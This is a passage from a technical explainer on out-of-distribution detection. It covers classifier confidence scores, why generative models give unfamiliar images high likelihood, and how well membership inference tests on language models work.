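In the best-known early result for ODIN, Liang and colleagues took a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and tested it on crops from TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories. At 95% detection of familiar images, ODIN cut the false-positive rate, the share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones, to 4.3%, from 34.7% with MSP. The same kind of network trained on 100 categories did worse. On TinyImageNet images that were shrunk instead of cropped, ODIN reduced its false-positive rate from 82.2% to 44.3%, again at 95% detection.

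Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature and ε for each unfamiliar dataset using 1,000 images from that dataset, which a deployed detector wouldn't have. They report that the choice of tuning images seems unimportant. *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Lee and AlRegib, 2020), which used a different network, reports a much smaller advantage for ODIN, with an AUROC of 0.92 against TinyImageNet compared with 0.90 for MSP.

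Lee and AlRegib's own method gives each test image an artificial label that marks every category as correct, then runs a full backward pass to measure how strongly the loss would change each group of weights. With photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, it reached an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.88 for MSP. The forward pass doesn't compute these gradients, so they have to be calculated separately. The comparison also favours their method, because they trained a small detector on gradients from both the familiar and the unfamiliar datasets.

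The scores are far less reliable on larger photographs with more categories. Li and colleagues tested 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and found an average FPR95 above 60% for scores based on logits, including MSP and energy. A hospital using a detector of that quality on 990 ordinary scans and 10 unfamiliar ones would get about 50 false alarms and catch at most four of the unfamiliar scans. They also observe that MSP often still matches newer methods, so nearly a decade of new scores has brought less progress than the early results suggested.

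Better training has helped more. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares methods on a task where the unfamiliar images come from categories withheld from training. The table gives some of the resulting AUROCs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Largest logit of a well-trained classifier | 0.94 | 0.83 |
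| Their new method | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The large improvement, between the first two rows, reflects both a different score and a better classifier. The new method, which also trains on artificial images near the edges of the known categories, adds little. Averages can also hide poor detection for some categories. *GHOST*, which adjusts the logits using a statistical model of each category's features, reports that detection can vary widely from one known category to another.

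### Near-certainty far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a common type of classifier produce a near-certain prediction. Adjusting the classifier's temperature cannot fix this.

Each unit in a ReLU network adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called a bias. It outputs the result if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so for a given input some units are on and the rest are off. As long as the same units stay on, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

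Each on/off pattern applies in one region of the space of inputs. There are finitely many regions, and they are convex, which means that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it. Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. The input moves along a straight line away from zero, and this line can't leave a convex region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, each logit is

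z_k = s_k α + a_k,

where the slope s_k and the constant a_k no longer change. The label with the steepest slope pulls further and further ahead of the others, and its probability approaches 1. The exception is a tie for the steepest slope, which happens only in rare directions unless two labels have identical weights in that region.

For example, suppose there are two labels with logits 2α and α. The confidence is

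e^(2α) / (e^(2α) + e^α) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α)),

which is 0.73 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and above 0.9999 at α = 10. A temperature of 2 would halve the logits, so it would take an α of 20 to reach the same confidence.

The theorem applies to softmax confidence, not to every score. If the two logits were −α and −2α, confidence would rise in the same way as α grows, but the largest logit would fall and the energy score would correctly mark the input as unfamiliar. If the logits were 2α and α, the energy score would fail too. Mahalanobis distance normally flags such inputs in either case, because the features also move along a straight line, away from every category's average.

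Real images have a limited range of brightness, so their pixel values can't be multiplied indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much they had to multiply images of random noise before a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then cut the pixel values back to the valid range, and over 98% of the noise images still received a confidence above 95%.

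In some classifiers, the probabilities instead become equal far from the training data, because the logits depend on the distance to stored training examples and fade to zero as that distance grows. Hein and colleagues prove this for radial basis function networks, which are classifiers of this kind, and regard getting the same guarantee from a modern neural network as an open problem.

### Why shifted inputs often get cautious predictions

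Experiments with more ordinary kinds of unfamiliar input often give the opposite result. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on data increasingly unlike the training data, including photographs with added noise, sketches of the same objects, and product reviews from a different source. As the difference grew, the outputs tended to move towards one constant prediction.

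That constant was usually close to the best guess that ignores the input. For a digit classifier trained on equal numbers of each digit, this is a probability of 10% for each. For a network that predicts a number and a margin of uncertainty, it is roughly the average value with a wide margin. Kang and colleagues saw the predicted margin grow as the shift increased, which rules out the explanation that every output shrinks towards zero.

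They attribute the drift to features weakening as they pass through the network. A layer's weights respond strongly to only a few directions in its input, and training aligns the features of familiar images with those directions. Suppose a layer responds only to the first of two activations. A familiar image with activations (5, 0) produces a signal of 5, while an unfamiliar image with activations (3, 4), which have the same overall length, produces a signal of 3. If this happens in several layers, little of the original signal is left, and the output depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input.

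In the networks they examined, the output from the biases alone was close to the best constant guess. This might be because of the order in which networks learn. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) report in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that networks first learn to reproduce how common each label is, ignoring the input, and only later learn to use the input.

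This drift towards a constant prediction can make a network abstain on unfamiliar inputs without a separate detector. Kang and colleagues trained a network to classify images into ten categories by predicting the reward for each possible answer. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining earns 0. Always choosing the same category earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points, so the best constant prediction favours abstaining. The network abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier drifts towards equal probabilities for the ten labels, but it still picks one because it has no option to abstain.

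### How both can be true

The two results involve different ways of moving away from the training data. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by α multiplies every logit by α. Suppose a familiar image gives logits of 20 and 10, and a rotated version with the same overall brightness gives 0.2 and 0.1 because its features match the weights poorly. Confidence falls from above 0.9999 to 0.52. Multiplying the rotated image by 100 raises its logits to 20 and 10, which returns confidence to above 0.9999.

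Kang and colleagues' theory covers only inputs up to a fixed size, so it doesn't conflict with a theorem about inputs that grow without limit. Rotation, fog or a change of drawing style mostly alters an image's pattern and leaves the pixel values in their usual range. The feature-norm result is also a tendency with exceptions, such as the adversarial inputs Kang and colleagues mention, which are deliberately altered to fool the network.

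In Hein and colleagues' experiments, a digit classifier had an average confidence of 0.99 on test digits and 0.46 on smoothed noise. When an algorithm searched near each noise image for pixel changes that would raise the confidence, the average for noise rose to 1.00. Checking for low confidence is therefore decent protection against some accidental shifts, but almost none against someone who deliberately alters inputs to pass the check.

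### The familiarity hypothesis

Feature shrinkage suggests that a detector might work without responding to anything new in an image. The familiarity hypothesis, proposed in 2022, is that classifier-based detectors mostly respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

Suppose the logit for "cat" is 3 × whiskers + 2 × pointed ears + 1 × fur, where each word stands for how strongly that feature is active. A photograph of a cat activates each feature at 2, so the logit is 12. A photograph of a teapot activates only pointed ears and fur, each at 0.5, perhaps because of its spout and a woollen tea cosy, so the logit is 1.5. If the logits for "dog" and "fox" are no higher, a threshold of 5 on the largest logit flags the teapot as unfamiliar. But no feature represents a teapot, and the network would respond in much the same way to anything else without whiskers.

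The hypothesis predicts two specific mistakes. If a curtain hides everything but the cat's fur, the logit falls to 2 and the detector raises a false alarm. If the teapot stands next to a fully visible cat, the logit stays at 12 and the detector misses the teapot. A detector in a car could likewise miss an unfamiliar vehicle when an ordinary one is in the same picture. Finding the separate objects first and scoring each one could reduce the problem, provided the object finder detects things it was never trained to find.

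Someone could make an unfamiliar input score as familiar by adding patterns that activate familiar features. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) studies attacks on familiarity scores, including maximum softmax probability (MSP).

The shrinking features that Kang and colleagues measured fit the hypothesis. So does the observation in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) that objects from new categories usually produce much weaker last-layer activations than objects from the training data. But weak activations show only that familiar features are missing. Testing whether detectors overlook useful information about new features requires adding that information and seeing whether detection improves.

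Sivaprasad and Fritz looked for unfamiliar images using a type of network designed so that a single linear calculation summarises everything it does to a given input. They compared that summary with the input and counted a poor match as novelty, because it meant the image contained something the calculation did not account for. Their final score combined this measure with a conventional one, the distance between the image's features and those of known examples.

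The combination reduced missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult tests, which supports the claim that familiarity alone is not enough. But the average gain was small. Across the eight datasets in the main comparison, its AUROC averaged 0.946, compared with 0.939 for the strongest rival, although the paper's text reports an improvement of more than 2.5 percentage points.

A related failure is the tendency to mistake new categories for similar known ones with high confidence, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap". A wolf has nearly all the features of a dog, so a detector that looks for missing features has little evidence that the wolf is new.

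### Whether the scores answer the right question

Li and colleagues argue that Mahalanobis distance measures whether an input's features are unusual, and that maximum softmax probability (MSP) measures whether the classifier is unsure of the label. They conclude that better formulas won't solve these problems, because neither score measures whether the input resembles the training data.

The clearest failure of looking for unusual features comes from a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on dogs. Training had not required a feature that separates cats from dogs, so the network produced overlapping features for the two. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

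To estimate how often this happens in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, labelled as such, which gave it an unfair advantage over real detectors. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on a difficult set of new categories fell more than five points short of perfect. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might find a difference that a linear one misses. Real detectors still did considerably worse than the linear classifier.

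Much of the remaining gap came from features irrelevant to the task. When Li and colleagues restricted Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions, its AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the directions that helped with one set of images hurt on others, so a designer who doesn't know which images to expect can't choose them in advance.

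A classifier's uncertainty about labels is an unreliable sign that an input is unlike its training data. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard on it, and a classifier can be unsure which to name even though the photograph is typical of its training data. Scores based on logits separated such photographs from images from new categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, classifiers were as confident about pictures of striped textures, for which they had no label, as about familiar photographs.

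#### Attempts at a remedy

One approach is to train the classifier to give every label the same probability on some unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues tried a version of this with artificial noise. It raised their CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.85 to 0.98. The AUROC for detecting photographs from the similar but separate CIFAR-100 categories stayed at about 0.85.

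When Li and colleagues trained a classifier on real photographs from outside its categories, it got better at detecting most semantic shifts, meaning inputs from new categories. But its accuracy on altered versions of the known categories fell by more than ten points, because it had learned to be uncertain about too many inputs. Adding a label for "anything else" has a similar weakness. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It rejected bottles and cans, but couldn't reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

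They also reject ensembles, and epistemic uncertainty in general, as the answer. They argue that unlimited photographs of cats and dogs would remove all uncertainty about the right weights, yet aeroplanes would still be unfamiliar. In their experiment, detection got worse as the training set grew, but they varied only a final linear layer on top of fixed features. Whole networks could agree on every cat and dog and still disagree about aeroplanes, because the training data doesn't determine their outputs for aeroplanes. The argument is therefore weaker for ensembles of separately trained networks than for the case they tested.

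Their main point is hard to dispute for near shifts, where a classifier may lack the information that any score would need. It matters less in practice when the unfamiliar inputs look very different, since a score that measures something other than unfamiliarity can still be correlated with it. The detector's purpose also matters. If a scan comes from a new machine but the classifier labels it correctly, a hospital may not want an alarm. It would rather know when the label is likely to be wrong, and label uncertainty is a reasonable guide to that. Li and colleagues similarly advise designers to decide whether they want a network to cope with a shift or to flag it.

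### Which training data?

Many classifiers now start from a network pre-trained on a large general collection and add a final layer to learn a particular task. Such a classifier has two sets of training data, so an input may resemble one but not the other. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, tested this with networks pre-trained on ImageNet, then adapted to CIFAR-10. Their unfamiliar images were new ImageNet photographs from categories outside CIFAR-10's ten.

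The result depended heavily on the pre-training method. Using MSP, a network pre-trained with category labels detected these photographs with an AUROC of 0.96. A network pre-trained without labels, with MoCo v2, scored 0.69, although the two were almost equally accurate on CIFAR-10. Using energy instead widened the gap to 0.99 versus 0.62. When the task had 100 categories, the second network's AUROC with energy was 0.35, so it usually ranked the outside photographs as more familiar than the inside ones.

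Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how each network arranges its features. Training with labels packs each ImageNet category into a tight cluster, and these clusters tend to lie outside the areas that the final layer assigns to the new task's labels. Training without labels leaves the photographs more scattered, and many fall inside those areas. Miyai and colleagues recommend using the pre-trained features to measure an input's distance from the task's training examples, without the final layer's label boundaries. This uses distinctions that the pre-trained network has learned but the final layer ignores, which partly answers the complaint that a classifier learns only what separates its own categories.

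### Text

The same scores can fail on language. Li and colleagues tested a version of the language model BART fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96% of the time on its own dataset. They also tested its uncertainty scores on two other datasets, SNLI and QNLI. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted more than 95% of those from SNLI and more than 92% of those from QNLI, about as many as random scores would have accepted.

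Whether the SNLI result is a failure depends partly on what counts as unlike the training data. SNLI requires the same three judgements about sentences from a different source, so a good model should handle many of its examples with confidence. The QNLI result is a clearer failure because the task is different and involves deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

It is unclear what counts as an unfamiliar input for a general chatbot, because its training data covers so many subjects and styles. A chatbot also doesn't choose from a short list of labels, so uncertainty between labels can't be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. Generative models of images can assign higher probabilities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, so the probability a chatbot assigns to an input may not reliably measure how closely that input resembles the training data.

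## Why high likelihood does not show that an input is familiar

A generative model learns a probability distribution over inputs, whereas a classifier learns only what separates its labels. The generative model therefore seems better suited to measuring how closely an input resembles the training data. Training raises the probability of the training examples, and since the total must stay at 1, other inputs have to get less. Inputs like the training data should therefore have a high likelihood and strange ones a low likelihood. In 1994, long before there were good generative models of photographs, Christopher Bishop suggested using this to detect unfamiliar inputs.

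### House numbers and photographs

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested whether high likelihood shows that an input is familiar. The researchers trained three kinds of model on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave them photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The models were Glow, which turns an image into noise through a series of reversible steps; PixelCNN, which predicts one pixel at a time; and a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. All three gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs they had been trained on.

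The table shows Glow's results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of values in the image. Lower numbers mean higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | New images of the same kind | Images of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Pictures of clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

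A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 in all. The difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, so the likelihood of a typical house number is about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports that Glow's likelihood, used as a detector on the same datasets, had an AUROC of 0.083, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

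The gap in likelihood was there throughout training, and averaging five separately trained models barely changed it. It did not appear in the other direction, as a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers. Newer models have the same problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) reports it for a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step.

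Stranger still, the models trained on CIFAR-10 never generate anything that looks like a house number.

### Typicality

For continuous inputs, likelihood is a density, or probability per unit of volume. The chance that a sample lands in a region depends on both the density there and the region's volume, and with thousands of dimensions the volume can matter far more.

Suppose a model generates 3,072 independent values, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density at distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it is highest at the centre. A sample's squared distance is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so most samples lie near a distance of √3072 ≈ 55, and more than 99.9% fall between 53 and 58. The density at the centre is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher than at √3072, but the volume within distance r is proportional to r³⁰⁷², so the region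 around the centre is so small that practically no samples fall there. If the centre is a plain grey image, that image has the highest likelihood, but the model will practically never generate it.

The region where samples do land is called the typical set. In a follow-up, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. For a batch of inputs, their test computes

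|average of −log p(x) − H|,

where H is the average of −log p(x) on the training data, and flags the batch if the result is above a threshold. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and all batches of ten.

Testing in batches is often impractical, since most real inputs arrive one at a time and a batch may mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports good results for the same test on single images, using a newer type of model. More fundamentally, no test of this kind can separate inputs whose likelihoods coincide. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 photographs overlapped almost completely with those of the faces, so the test could not tell them apart.

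The bell curve also suggests why house numbers score so high. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around the average. Under the bell-curve model, data with mean 0 and variance v has an expected log-likelihood of −½ × 3072 × v plus a constant, so reducing v from 1 to 0.8 raises the expected log-likelihood by 307 nats. In their first paper, Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate version of this result for a simplified Glow. Their version predicts that house numbers will have a higher likelihood with almost any weights. It also correctly predicts that fading an image towards grey raises its likelihood.

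Others attribute the problem to models that fit the data badly. If the data form two clusters, around −1 and 1, a single bell curve fitted to them peaks at 0, where there is no data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) uses an example like this to argue that a model of the wrong form can be expected to give strange inputs high likelihoods. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues that the failure of plain likelihood isn't clear evidence of a bad fit, because a generalised typicality test works well on the earlier benchmarks. Both could be right, since in many dimensions even a perfectly fitted bell curve peaks where almost no samples fall.

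### Simple images

Smaller variance is one form of simplicity. Serrà and colleagues compared twelve datasets under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and found that images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, followed by handwritten characters and digits on plain backgrounds. Random noise had the lowest. They then averaged the noise images over larger and larger blocks until each image was one flat colour. The likelihood rose steadily, though the images never resembled the training data.

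An image's simplicity can be measured by its file size after lossless compression. Models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to images with smaller files, with a correlation stronger than −0.9, so file size alone would detect unfamiliar images about as well as the model's likelihood does. Similarly, *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) reports that a search for the images to which diffusion models give the highest densities found blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons.

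*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) connects simplicity with typicality. Simple images can vary in only a few directions, so a model can give them a very high density even though the region they occupy has very little probability, which would explain why the model never generates them. The paper's detector therefore uses both the likelihood and an estimate of the number of directions, and it did much better than likelihood alone.

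### What flow models learn

Glow belongs to a family called normalizing flows. A flow is a reversible function g that turns an image x into a point g(x) in a space where the training images should follow a bell curve. The log-likelihood is

log p(x) = log p_Z(g(x)) + log |det ∂g/∂x|,

where p_Z is the density of the bell curve and the second term measures how much g stretches the space around x. An image scores well if the flow can stretch the space a lot and still put the image fairly close to the centre.

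*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) explains how a flow can stretch images of house numbers and still place them near the centre. Each step of the flow leaves some pixels unchanged, uses them to predict the others, subtracts the prediction and multiplies the remainder. If a pixel has the value 100 and the prediction is 99, the remainder is 1, and multiplying it by 10 gives only 10. If the prediction is 60, the remainder is 40, and the same multiplication gives 400, which is far from the centre. Accurate predictions therefore allow more stretching and a higher likelihood.

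In a common design, the visible and hidden pixels form a checkerboard, so the flow can predict a hidden pixel from its neighbours, which usually have a similar colour. This works even better on a picture of a house number than on a picture of a frog, because the house number has larger patches of one colour.

Even hiding the whole top or bottom half of the image did not prevent this, because an early step in the flow encoded information about one half in the other, and a later step used it. A flow trained only on clothing could therefore predict the hidden half of a handwritten digit almost perfectly.

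When Kirichenko and colleagues restricted how much information the predictions could use, a flow trained on clothing gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing. The same change to a flow trained on faces narrowed the gap with house numbers but didn't close it. Training a flow on features from a pre-trained classifier instead of pixels worked better. The AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers rose from 0.06 to 0.73, which is still too low for reliable detection.

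They also prove that maximising the likelihood of the training data doesn't determine which other inputs score highly. In any model with a bounded density, tiny balls around the training images contain almost none of the probability, because they have almost no volume. Moving the rest of the probability to images of house numbers, or anywhere else, while keeping the density inside the balls unchanged gives a new model with exactly the same training loss. The likelihood a real model assigns to other images depends on its architecture and how it was trained.

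### Would a perfect model help?

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue that even knowing the exact density wouldn't be enough to tell which inputs are anomalous, because an input's density depends on the coordinates used to describe it.

Suppose 90% of the data is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 10% evenly between 1 and 2. The densities are 0.9 and 0.1, so the upper interval looks unusual. Now squeeze the upper interval to a twentieth of its length. It still holds the same 10% of the data, but its density is now 2, so the lower interval looks unusual instead. Anyone can undo the squeezing, so it has lost no information. In general, a reversible change of coordinates f gives

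p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|,

with the absolute value of a determinant in place of |f′(x)| when there are several coordinates.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that transforming a single coordinate can give the inputs almost any densities. One such transformation makes the density the same everywhere, which defeats the typicality test too. With at least two coordinates, a transformation can swap the densities of a normal input and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) shows the same problem in searches for rare events among background events, where selecting low-density events can fail after a change of variables.

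The argument assumes that whether something is an anomaly doesn't depend on how it was recorded. A photograph, for example, doesn't become stranger when a camera stores it with a different brightness curve. So with unlimited data, an ideal method should give the same answer after any continuous, reversible change of coordinates. The theorems also assume that every possible input has a density above zero.

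One reply is to deny that last assumption. If no CIFAR-10 photograph could ever be a house number, the correct density for house numbers is zero in any coordinates. On this view, which Le Lan and Dinh attribute to a concurrent paper, the problem is that the models estimate the density badly. Le Lan and Dinh answer correctly that adding even slight random noise to the photographs makes the density positive everywhere. But in ordinary pixel coordinates the density of a house number could still be extremely low, and a perfect model might well rank the two datasets correctly. The theorems therefore show that using likelihood to judge familiarity requires a justified choice of coordinates, but not that a poor choice caused the CIFAR-10 result.

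Le Lan and Dinh accept another reply, that people don't choose coordinates to make the test fail, but they point out that nobody chose pixels to make it work either.

### Comparing two models

Dividing one density by another removes the dependence on coordinates, since a change of coordinates alters both by the same factor. In the example above, a reference distribution spread evenly between 0 and 2 has a density of 0.5, so the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2. Squeezing the upper interval raises the two densities there to 2 and 10, but their ratio is still 0.2.

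Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, score an input by

log p(x) − log q(x),

where p is a model of the training data and q a background model, trained on copies of the data in which they had replaced some values at random. The noise destroys shapes but preserves cruder properties, such as how much of the picture is black. If both models predict those properties equally well, they cancel, leaving the part of the likelihood that depends on the content.

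Serrà and colleagues use a compressor as the second model. Their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where L(x) is the image's compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. Higher scores mean less familiar. Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits under the model and 5 under the compressor, and a house number takes 2.4 and 2.6. The scores are −1.5 and −0.2, so the house number correctly counts as less familiar, despite its higher likelihood.

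| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Second model | AUROC, likelihood alone | AUROC, with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, digits | Background model | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | Background model | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | Compressor (with Glow) | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Compressor (with Glow) | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Compressor (with PixelCNN++) | 0.526 | 0.535 |
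| DNA of known bacteria, of newly discovered ones | Background model | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The comparison works very well when the unfamiliar images are much simpler than the familiar ones, the case it was designed to fix. It helps less with CIFAR-100, whose photographs are about as complex as CIFAR-10's. The DNA result is probably the best guide to practical use, because scientists discovered the unfamiliar bacteria after a cut-off date.

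Comparing with a second model requires an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like. A compressor is a suitable second model if the designer expects those inputs to be simple, but it helps little when a hospital's new scanner produces images as complex as the old one's. Ren and colleagues used stand-in anomalies, such as grey versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, to choose how much noise to add. Plain likelihood also makes such an assumption, since using it is equivalent to comparing with a second model that is uniform in whatever coordinates are used.

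No fix is generally accepted. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still treats the paradox as unsolved, and objects that existing fixes all reduce a model's output to one or a few numbers.

### When detection cannot be learned

Any detector must assume something about unfamiliar inputs, whether or not it uses likelihood. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) studies when a learner that sees only familiar data can get close to the best possible detector as the amount of data grows. The paper gives a necessary condition for this, proves that this condition fails in several settings, and identifies more restricted settings in which detection can be learned.

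One obstacle is that the same input can occur among both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose an image is three times as common among familiar inputs as among unfamiliar ones, and a detector receives both kinds equally often. The detector has to give the same answer each time it receives this image, so it will be wrong about the image at least a quarter of the time, however much data it has.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection may be impossible to learn even when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap and the amount of data needed is allowed to vary from case to case. Informally, the difficulty is that an image unlike any training example might come from outside the familiar distribution or from a rare part of it that the sample missed, and the training data is the same in both cases.

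Detection becomes possible when the unfamiliar inputs are limited in some way. For example, suppose the familiar inputs fill a bounded region and every unfamiliar input is at least some fixed distance from all of them. A detector with enough data can then accept inputs close to a training example and reject the rest.

### Repetitive strings and rare pages

Text is made of separate tokens, so its likelihood is an actual probability and the argument about continuous coordinates doesn't directly apply. The argument about typicality still applies. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but that sequence will never occur in practice.

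An invented word, "quindle", could be repeated until it fills 100 tokens. A language model might give each of the first ten tokens a log-probability of −5 nats and, once the pattern is obvious, give each remaining token a probability of 0.98. The total log-likelihood would be about −52 nats, or −0.5 per token. A 100-token passage from a village museum's web page, which was in the training data once, might average −3 nats per token, for a total of −300, because the names and opening hours are hard to predict. The model would therefore give the repeated word a probability e²⁴⁸ times that of the museum passage, even though the repeated string was never in the training data.

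These figures are invented, but GPT-2 Small did become more confident on the second copy of a repeated passage. The DNA experiment is the closest measured parallel to a language model, because its model predicts a sequence one letter at a time, as a language model does with tokens. The DNA model's likelihoods depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which is of little use for telling whether a bacterium is new.

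Averaging per token brings back a version of the coordinate problem. A name with a log-likelihood of −8 nats averages −8 per token if the tokeniser treats it as one token, but −2 if the tokeniser splits it into four. Le Lan and Dinh mention tokenisation as an arbitrary choice that changes the probabilities.

Training on the museum page may still have raised its score, perhaps from −3.1 to −3.0 nats per token. Scores vary far more than that between texts, so detecting the increase requires an estimate of what the page would have scored without that training. This is why many membership tests use a reference model.

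## Whether a particular document was in the training data

A membership inference test is meant to determine whether a particular document was in a model's training data. Researchers usually call these tests attacks because many study them as a threat to privacy. They could also help an author show that a company trained a model on their book, or help a developer find exam questions that leaked into the training data.

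Most tests start from the model's loss on the document. Training on a document lowers this loss, so in the simplest test, a low loss is a sign of membership. But some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them, and *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* compares several ways of correcting for this.

One method divides the model's loss on a text by the text's size after compression with zlib, a standard program. A low loss on a nursery rhyme is unremarkable if the rhyme also compresses to a very small size.

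Another score, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the k% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. Suppose five tokens have log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4 and −4. Their average is −1, but with k = 20 the score is −4. The idea is that an unusual surname or number shows the effect of training more clearly than "of the", which any model predicts well.

A third correction uses a reference model, and the score is

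loss under the reference model − loss under the target model.

If a text is hard for both models, comparing them cancels out that difficulty. The comparison works only if the reference model did not train on the document, which is difficult to ensure because developers tend to collect much the same web pages.

### Successes that measured the date

Several papers have reported AUROCs of about 0.8 for tests like these. To measure a test's accuracy, researchers need documents they know were in the training data and others they know were not. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers have often sorted documents by date instead. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as the documents in the training data and pages about events after the start of 2023 as the documents outside it.

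Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate members from non-members without querying the model being tested. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best published attack on WikiMIA identified 43.2% of members. Checking whether the latest date in the text was before 2023 identified 52.3%, and a classifier based on which words the text contained identified 94.7%.

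They did the same for eight test sets and beat the best reported attack on every one, sometimes narrowly. Narrowing the gap in dates did not fully solve the problem. One set contained scientific papers posted in February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain either "GPT-4", which was released that month, or a phrase from the template of a conference with a March deadline.

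A blind classifier's success shows that attacks could succeed on these test sets by relying on dates, but doesn't prove that they do. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* has more direct evidence, from a model with 12 billion weights and public training data. With Wikipedia members and non-members from the same period, the reference score had an AUROC of 0.579. Replacing the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards raised the AUROC to 0.796, with the same model and members. On average, the newer articles shared only 14% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, compared with over 30% for the original non-members. The increase therefore reflected the newer articles' weaker resemblance to the training data, rather than better detection of membership.

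When members and non-members came from the same period, nearly every test scored below 0.6. On a sample of the whole dataset, the loss got 0.513 and the reference score got 0.558. These low scores could mean that training on a document once leaves hardly any trace, or that the tests miss it. Telling which requires knowing how the same model would have turned out without the document.

### A coin flip and a twin

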